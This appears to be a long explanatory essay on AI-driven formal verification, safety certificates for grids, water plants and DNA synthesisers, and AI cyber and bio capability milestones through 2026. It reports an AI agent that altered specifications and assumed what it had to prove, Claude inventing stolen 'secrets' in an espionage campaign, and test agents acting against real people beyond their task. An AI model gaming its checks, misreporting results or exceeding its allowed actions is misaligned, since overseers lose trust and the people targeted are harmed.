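Lahiri is nevertheless hopeful, because AI can ask users what they want. A system called TiCoder writes several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study and its tasks were small, but answering yes or no about an example is much easier than reading a logical formula. AI can also draft the rules, and in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, AI-written rules caught one in eight.

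In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026), who has a doctorate in formal proof, describes writing specifications for a small logic solver and leaving nearly all the code and proofs to an AI agent. The most important specification was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack forgot parts of it. When the agent concluded that something couldn't be proved, it produced counterexamples that explained the problem well. But it also altered specifications and assumed facts it was supposed to prove. Spiwack thinks writing the program by hand, without proofs, would have been quicker, and advises keeping the statements that matter in a separate place, where any change is easy to notice.

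Software companies are starting to organise work this way. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, a team reviews and approves what the software should do, an agent writes it, and Verus checks the proof. The kit is too new to show whether busy teams will read the specifications carefully. A second AI can't do the reading for them yet. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, AI judges missed 26% of the bad specifications that running tests exposed.

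Some valuable specifications are also short. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Few people could misread that rule. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, but users would quickly notice that their files weren't shrinking, and they would lose no data. The dangerous gaps are in rules about rare events and hostile users, because nobody notices those gaps until they have caused harm.

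Specification is the bottleneck for some properties but not others. Specifying that no input can crash a library takes little more than a good model of the machine, and proving it removes flaws that attackers value. For access rules, payments and safety limits, writing the correct specification is now often harder than proving that the software meets it.

### Behind proof skill, and catching up unevenly

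AI's ability to write specifications lags behind its ability to find proofs. In May 2026, a prover could solve nearly 88% of the university contest problems in one benchmark, while most leading models could write a faithful specification for little more than half of the programming problems in another, even with complete instructions. The benchmarks differ too much to measure the gap exactly. But AI also often fails to specify problems that it can program correctly, which is stronger evidence of the lag.

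The gap will probably narrow fastest where the intended behaviour already exists in a checkable form, such as a published standard, an older program that works, or a large set of tests. Agarwal and colleagues' tests score a specification automatically, so developers could use them for reinforcement learning, just as they use Lean's kernel to train provers. Specifications can't be scored this way until someone has decided what the software should do.

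The water company is partly in that position. An AI could draft the controller's specification in a day and show that a controller that adds no chlorine would satisfy it. It could also generate questions about what the controller should do if two sensors disagree, or if a fire crew suddenly draws half the supply. The company's engineers and its regulator would still have to answer those questions, and any reduction in the invented timetable's 18 months would depend on how quickly they could agree.

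## Why guarantees come sooner for software than for biology or the physical world

The water company's engineers and regulator can settle the controller's specification by agreeing on it, but the world model must match the real water system, so someone has to measure how fast chlorine decays in the pipes.

How much people have to measure depends on the claim they want to prove, for example that a program never writes outside its memory, that a controller keeps a power grid stable, or that a DNA sequence is harmless to people.

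| | Program stays within its memory | Controller keeps a grid stable | DNA sequence is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | What each processor instruction does | Laws of electricity, and how each piece of equipment responds | How molecules act in a human body |
| Fully known? | Yes, because people wrote them | The laws are, the equipment only roughly | No |
| What people must measure | Almost nothing | Which equipment is running, its settings, and the voltages and flows | Human cells and immune systems, and how they vary |
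| How a model error shows | The chip and the model disagree in a test | Recordings disagree with simulations, or the power fails | People fall ill, perhaps long afterwards |

A proof about software can cover every possible input, so nobody has to measure the input first. The proof relies on a model of the rules the processor follows. The processor's designers set those rules, so a chip that breaks them is faulty. If the model contains a mistake, engineers can find it by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip, millions of times and without risk.

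Even when software is formally verified, the proof doesn't guarantee how the physical system will behave. Andrew Dickson, who criticised the proposals for provably safe AI in a 2024 essay, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in the lander's computer system, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

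### When the model of a grid is wrong

A power grid is stable if its voltages and frequency return to normal after a disturbance, such as the loss of a power station. Physicists have known the laws of electricity since the nineteenth century, but whether a particular grid recovers also depends on thousands of generators, automatic controls and safety switches.

In August 1996, engineers' models of the grid in western North America predicted that swings in the power flow would die away. Instead the swings grew until more than seven million people lost power, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). When Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt simulated the events on the standard model in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), the results didn't match the recordings until they had made several additions and corrections to the model. A proof of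 the grid's stability based on the standard model would have been logically valid, but its conclusion would have been false for the real grid. NASPI, a North American group that promotes precise grid measurement, reports that inaccurate models contributed to several other outages. Instruments that record the grid in fine detail now let engineers find some of these errors before they contribute to a blackout.

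A model can also go out of date overnight. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, and ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators together. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, adds that one generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. Fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other recorded day in 2025, so a proof about the previous day's grid would have described a different system.

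Solar panels and batteries make the modelling harder. They connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their current, and the grid's stability can depend sensitively on how each inverter is programmed. *Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026) considers the case where no single party has the full model because different companies own the plants. Whoever has to write the proof then lacks some of the rules that others know.

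### The objections

Dickson's main objection is that proofs work on symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that anyone could turn into symbols. Dickson argues that to predict what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

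Even perfect rules would need accurate data about starting conditions. Dickson cites a 2024 map of one millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would fill about 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity give physicists complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Another reader answered that nobody could work out from these laws alone how water freezes under pressure. Scientists work it out by combining the laws with measurements of ice. This objection matters more for verification than Omohundro's point, because a prover can use only rules that it can calculate with.

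Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, makes a related case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds separates the property people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality, and expects substantial difficulty in getting from each to the next. In this view, adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The talk compares asking for a DNA synthesiser that proves its products safe to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

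Hatfield-Dodds also objects that large AI models are far too big to verify. This objection matters less, because the proposals would check the AI's outputs instead.

### Conservative bounds

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that a model can leave much unknown and still be right about what it states. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" is less exact than a forecast of 43 degrees but more likely to be true. Ammann calls a model built this way a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that can't.

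The water company could use one. Suppose the chlorine limit in its tank is 4 milligrams per litre, the pumps can add at most 0.3 milligrams per litre an hour, and the chlorine decays at a rate of at least 10% an hour. The level *c* changes at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = *u* − *kc*

where *u* is what the pumps add and *k* is the decay rate. To pass 4, the level would have to reach 4 without falling. But at that point the pumps add at most 0.3 an hour, while decay removes at least 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The level must be falling, so if it starts below 4 it never exceeds 4.

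The engineers didn't need the exact decay rate, the starting level or even the controller's program. This is a good answer to Dickson's point about starting conditions, at least for a tank.

The assumed bound on the decay rate still has to be true. Chlorine decays more slowly in cold water. If the rate dropped to 5% an hour in winter, decay would remove only 0.2 an hour at the limit, and pumps running at full power would push the level towards 6. Lean would still accept the proof, because the error would be in the 10% rate that the proof assumes.

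The engineers could more cautiously assume a decay rate of only 4% an hour and limit the pumps to 0.15. But in a hot summer, with decay at 50% an hour, the pumps could maintain a level of only 0.3, which might be too little to disinfect the water. Bounds that are certain to hold may therefore be too loose to be useful. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea that useful bounds are feasible "risible" and the whole programme vaporware, but would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose a bet.

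That seems too pessimistic about tanks, because the engineers can measure the water's temperature and change the pump limit with the season. With a new pathogen, nobody knows which few measurements would serve the same purpose.

Ammann also wants a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the system runs. If they disagree, a simple backup controller takes over. The main controller then needs only a much weaker proof that, for the next few steps, the backup could still return the system to safety. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but thinks they would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but the monitor is still useful because it can detect that the chlorine is decaying more slowly than the proof assumes.

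Omohundro's main reply is that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, as the water company would by fitting small pumps, instead of verifying whatever already exists. For example, a computer could check that a bridge design follows engineering rules. One reader objected that those rules work because the engineer wants the bridge to stand. A person or an AI trying to make it fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out.

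### Certificates for machines

The argument about the tank is an example of a barrier certificate. This is a function *B* of the system's state that is

- zero or positive in every permitted starting state,
- negative in every unsafe state, and
- increasing whenever it equals zero.

For the tank, *B* is 4 − *c*. The system could become unsafe only if *B* fell below zero, but *B* can only rise once it reaches zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

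A Lyapunov function is used in a similar way to prove stability. It is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. The height of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl behaves roughly like this. Both kinds of certificate let engineers check a few inequalities instead of an endless number of possible histories.

The hard part is finding the function, since no method works for every system. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, give this one for a system with two variables:

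*V* = 90*x*² + *y*²(75e^(2*x*) + 36e^*x* + 20)

Few engineers would guess the function, but checking it takes only calculus and some inequalities. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model to propose the function's terms and used a standard optimisation program to find the numbers. With five minutes per system, the method found acceptable functions for 92 of 109 systems from published work on control, compared with 68 for the best older method. Some of the 92 passed numerical checks instead of a full proof.

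*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) requires a proof for every certificate. An AI proposes a certificate and, if the system needs one, a rule for controlling the system. Software turns the proposal into a list of inequalities and tests them at sample points. Automatic solvers then search for counterexamples to most of the inequalities, and an AI agent tries to prove the rest in Lean, including any that the solvers can't settle within 30 seconds. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the AI that made the proposal, which tries again.

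This method verified 81 of 105 systems in two and a half hours. A single proposal with no feedback would have verified 63. The 81 certificates depended on 296 inequalities, of which the solvers settled 253 and Lean the other 43. Checking took an average of 2.5 seconds for systems described by polynomials and about four minutes for the others. So certificates are quick to check, though not always as quick as an ordinary proof, because checking them requires proving that each inequality holds at every point.

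Cao and colleagues also found that some older results relied on lenient standards. Existing tools verified 19 of 51 systems they could handle, but their standards sometimes ignore a small region around the target state. Only 11 of the 19 passed without such allowances. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) formalizes the underlying theory, so Lean's kernel can now check a certificate against an exact definition of stability.

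Most of these 105 systems have fewer than five variables, while a model of a national grid may have many thousands. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, 2026) has the closest result to the grid problem. It derives conditions that keep voltages within limits even while an attacker falsifies sensor readings and interferes with the equipment, provided the attack stays within set bounds. The demonstration network has five customers.

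Engineers may be able to certify larger grids by splitting up the proof. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) builds a certificate for a whole grid from separate certificates for each device, plus a condition on the network that joins them. Splitting the proof might also help owners who don't want to share their full models. For grids run by neural networks, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) suggests using other neural networks as certificates, because people may not be able to find a formula for one. But Fu and colleagues point out that solvers often run out of time on neural certificates for systems with only four to six variables.

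In both AI studies, researchers supplied the equations. The results are good evidence that AI can find certificates, which fits Dickson's expectation that AI would help with proofs, but they don't address his doubt that it would help enough with models.

### Verifying a DNA synthesiser

Ammann proposes a conservative bound for viruses too. A program would check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The program wouldn't need to simulate a whole body. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, for example, it would make 90,000 comparisons, each involving only a tiny patch of a cell.

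This is far easier than simulating a body, but still very hard. Each comparison would have to give a firm upper limit on what the two proteins can do, which an AI model's best guess doesn't provide. Ammann acknowledges that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only one kind of harm, so a sequence that passed might still code for a toxin or for a virus that kills wheat. Ammann presents the test as part of a larger defence, with antibodies kept ready for each threat, and accepts that the whole defence is beyond current abilities.

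Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on the same post. Under his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board, for example, would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the synthesiser would make nothing else, so a machine wouldn't have to work out which sequences are safe.

The specification might then read: *the machine makes a sequence only if it is on the current list and an authorised person has ordered it.* This is a claim about software. To prove it, an AI would have to show that the program checks the list's digital signature, compares every order with the list, and has no flaw that lets anyone skip these steps. The proofs about Signal's test program established similar properties, so this looks feasible with the AI of late 2026.

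Such a proof would leave several things open:

- **The list.** If the board permits a dangerous sequence by mistake, the verified machine will make it.
- **The chemistry.** The software may request one sequence and the machine produce another.
- **The machine itself.** Dickson asks how anyone can know that the device in front of them is the one in the proof, with no hidden back door. Ammann's answer is to link the two cryptographically, which requires hardware that people can't secretly alter.
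- **The customer.** Someone could order short, permitted pieces and join them, or buy an older synthesiser that has no such check.

A list of permitted sequences would also heavily burden research, because there are about 10^120 possible sequences of 200 DNA letters, and biologists often want one that nobody has made before. A list of forbidden sequences would restrict them much less, but it would let through any dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include. A proof can ensure that the machine checks every order against the list, but the protection still depends on how well biologists judged which sequences belong on it.

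### The order of protection

Proofs can therefore protect against cyberattacks sooner than against biological or physical threats. The rules that software follows are already written down, errors in the models are easy to find, and the projects of autumn 2026 produced guarantees within weeks. Cybersecurity is also the first application of ARIA's programme, with physical systems to follow.

Power grids and water plants will share some of this early protection, because attackers can reach their machinery through software. Verified software could block many of these attacks long before anyone proves that a national grid is stable. But it would do little to prevent a blackout like the one in 1996, which arose from the behavior of the grid itself.

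Proofs about physical systems will come later and unevenly, starting with small systems that people have measured well. A better prover can't speed up the measuring. If the water company has never recorded how its chlorine decays in winter, it has to wait for winter, and a full year of readings would take 12 of the 18 months that the invented timetable allows for the specification and world model. If it has ten years of records, an AI might fit the model in days.

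Proof can help only indirectly against biological weapons, by securing the synthesisers, the ordering systems and the computers that hold dangerous designs. A biosafety board couldn't use a better prover to determine whether an unfamiliar sequence belongs on its list. It would need biological evidence, much of it from slow experiments, and nobody should carry out the experiments that would settle the question for the most dangerous sequences.

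## When dangerous capabilities arrived

In October and November 2026, AI made proofs about real programs cheap. Whether that was soon enough depends on when AI became dangerous, which could mean any of three dates: when a test first showed a dangerous capability, when the public could first use a model that had it, or when someone was first harmed by it. These dates can be months apart and don't always come in that order.

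### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

AI caused harm early in cyberattacks. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code, and investigated it over the next ten days. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

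Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secrets it had stolen, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so similar campaigns using other companies' models could have gone unreported.

In tests, the models of that month were still weak at working alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models security tasks and records how long a human expert would need for each. It then estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. People who supervise a model can get much more out of it, because they can notice a failure and try again.

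### What government tests found in 2026

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded that trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six, and it completed the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could produce.

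Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or nearly five doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would have taken about 23 months from Sonnet 4.5, until August 2027. Mythos Preview was more than a year ahead of that. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

Such tasks mostly test one skill at a time. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, appears in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026.

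| Simulated network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 attempts completed |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 completed (2 of 10 in the first report) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 completed |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial equipment) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 completed |
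| Zero Energy (better defended) | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt succeeded |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run succeeded |

In April AISI warned that its ranges were easier than real networks. They had no defenders watching, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy partly addresses this, because AISI gave it stronger security controls and didn't deliberately plant a way in. But AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results may overstate what a customer can get the models to do.

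Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, found a similar jump. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solved 86 of 226 security challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used stronger language in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Project Glasswing and a short head start

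Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. The company thought the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and wanted defenders to have it first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used the model to look for flaws in their own systems, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

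The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic wrote that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would probably advance a lot within months. The head start lasted only weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described the promised lead as disappearing faster than expected.

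Many of the partners had a little longer because they had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Some defenders also worked fast. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, which sells formal verification, takes the number as a sign of how many flaws remain. It is also good evidence that a few weeks help if the software's owner can update it quickly.

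The unofficial site mythos.one dates the release of two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to 9 June, about nine weeks after Glasswing began. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, and Mythos 5 lifts some of these limits for trusted partners. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify. A model's public release date therefore doesn't clearly mark when the public gets its abilities, since some may be withheld. Such safeguards can fail, and the espionage group of 2025 got around Claude's.

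### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Perhaps 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 researchers suspected it had a serious flaw but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Researchers using OpenAI's models later found a way, according to *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026). There were two flaws, and *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

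The researchers had planned to coordinate disclosure of the flaws with PHP's developers, but details leaked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks to 17 October. PHP released emergency patches on 21 October, and that day operators around the world took websites offline. They did this as a precaution, so the shutdowns are not evidence of break-ins (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). This may be true, but attackers still had four days to exploit them before PHP released patches.

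Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell were less successful than many people feared. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026).

Then, on 25 October, the security company Dream observed a successful attack. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took control of 25 servers in four countries, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026) counts 24 in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. All were firewalls. On the attacker's computers, Dream found Claude Code, a security tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models, and nearly 40 scripts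 that looked as if AI had helped write them. This is good evidence that the attacker used AI, but it doesn't establish that the attack would have failed without it.

In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the world had overreacted. Twenty-five servers are very few for a language that runs most of the web, which supports the view that it had. But the patches and shutdowns presumably prevented some attacks that nobody can count.

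The attack on the firewalls relied on memory corruption, which Anthropic's proofs rule out in the code they cover. Anthropic published those proofs on 22 October, one day after PHP's patches.

Attackers have also targeted infrastructure. Galois reports that they used Claude and GPT models to help them try to break into the water system of the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico, home to more than five million people. An attempted intrusion falls far short of disabling a water plant, the event that sets the danger date in the invented timetable.

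### A laboratory trial with beginners

In biology, the best evidence on how AI affects what people can do comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 had the internet and the leading AI models with safety filters off, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI.

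Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real effect. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but only 6.6% did. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time.

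The more detailed results point to modest help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely.

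The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because the newest models in it came out in August 2025, when it was nearly over. Some of the problems that held the AI group back, such as wrong advice about which materials to use, look like things a better model would fix. Others may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

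The study also tested only beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained group. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret, so a real project would be harder.

### Two thresholds for biological weapons

AI companies have had to make decisions without waiting for better trials. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Showing that a model gives such help takes much more evidence than failing to rule it out, so the companies' caution is compatible with the trial's result.

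Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing kinds and a higher one for novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

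The distinction matters for the verified DNA synthesiser, because a list of forbidden sequences can't include a novel one. A model that crossed the higher threshold could therefore get around the list even if the synthesiser's software had no flaws.

No AI-assisted biological attack has been publicly documented, so biology is the only one of the three domains that still lacks the third kind of date, the date of first harm.

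### Agents that exceeded their instructions

There is no agreed test for the ability to act against human control. AI's share of AI research is an indirect measure, since research requires long stretches of independent work and could speed up the development of every other capability. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The steep rise is probably more reliable than the exact figure, but neither measures what a model would do if people tried to stop it.

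Some incidents bear more directly on control. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker has, and in a few runs they used it against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its work.

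These agents went beyond their assignment, which is much less serious than resisting human control. But the test was itself the incident, so defenders had no time to prepare.

### How long until anyone can download it

The buffer for misuse by people ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model catches up. Once a company has released such a model, it can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it on their own computers. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign only because the attackers were using its service.

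How far open-weight models trail the leading closed models depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

| What is compared | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
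| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo on the same date (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, Epoch AI's average (cited by Mozilla) | About 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cyber ability (Barry) | 6–7 months |

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. The doubling time for open models is shorter, at 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla also observes that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

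The cyber figure matters most for verified software. It is based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, a freely downloadable model matched its cyber abilities six to seven months after its announcement, in October or November 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Zellic published their proofs in the same weeks.

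OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so the same lag would put a downloadable equivalent in March or April 2027. Raschka's figure of 93 days would put it in December 2026. These dates are extrapolated from averages, and any single release could come months earlier or later. The use of DeepSeek and Kimi models in the October attack suggests that hostile users don't wait for an open model to match the leading ones before using it.

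### Why there is no single date

| Date | Domain | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Biology | Companies add safeguards because tests can't rule out help to novices | Public release |
| June–August 2025 | Biology | Trial finds no significant benefit to novices | Test |
| September 2025 | Cyber | AI does 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign | Harm |
| 7 April 2026 | Cyber | Project Glasswing gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | Restricted release |
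| April 2026 | Cyber | Mythos Preview completes a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Test |
| By 30 April 2026 | Cyber | GPT-5.5, with similar scores, is generally available | Public release |
| August 2026 | Autonomy | Claude leads an estimated 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Company estimate |
| August 2026 | Autonomy | AISI reports that agents under test acted against real people | Harm during a test |
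| September 2026 | Biology | Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as past its lower threshold | Company judgment |
| 25 October 2026 | Cyber | An attacker uses the PHP flaws to take over about 25 firewalls | Harm |
| November 2026 | Biology | Anthropic judges Mythos 5.2 to be below its higher threshold | Company judgment |
| 1 December 2026 | Cyber | AISI reports that two models beat its hardest range in every completed run | Test |

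None of these is the day on which AI became capable of catastrophe. To name that day, someone must first decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe, how skilled the person using the AI may be, how often the AI has to succeed and how well defended the target is. In cyberattack alone, different choices give very different answers:

- If AI only has to do most of the work in a real break-in, the date is September 2025.
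- If it has to take over a weakly defended network by itself, at least some of the time, the date is April 2026.
- If it has to take over a better-defended network reliably, the date is no later than 1 December 2026.
- If it has to cut off the water to a large city, there is no date yet.

In biology, the date depends mostly on the burden of proof. People who want to act as soon as nobody can rule out that AI could seriously help an attacker would date the danger to 2025. Those who want a trial that demonstrates such help are still waiting for one. Acting early costs money and inconveniences honest researchers, but waiting for a trial risks discovering the capability through an attack. Better tests won't settle how to weigh these harms, because that depends on values as well as evidence.

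For slow-moving systems, the choice of threshold may matter less than it seems. AI has already crossed three cyber thresholds within a span of 15 months, while installation alone takes 48 months for the water plants in the invented timetable.

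## How forecasts of AI mathematics compared with events

A water company that needs 48 months to install new controllers must start before the danger is obvious, so it has to rely on a forecast. Forecasts about AI mathematics are among the easiest to score, because several people and groups wrote down probabilities years ahead and the outcomes were fairly clear.

### A bet on the Olympiad

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI will be, discussed whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano first put it below 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, according to a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

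Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set the terms of a bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. The stake was credibility, measured in bits, where one bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to the other's. Yudkowsky had put the probability of gold at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

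AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025, and the market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's agreement. Here is how others had rated the chance in 2022:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Experts in a forecasting tournament | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% |
| Traders on Manifold, a play-money market | 40–58% in early trading |

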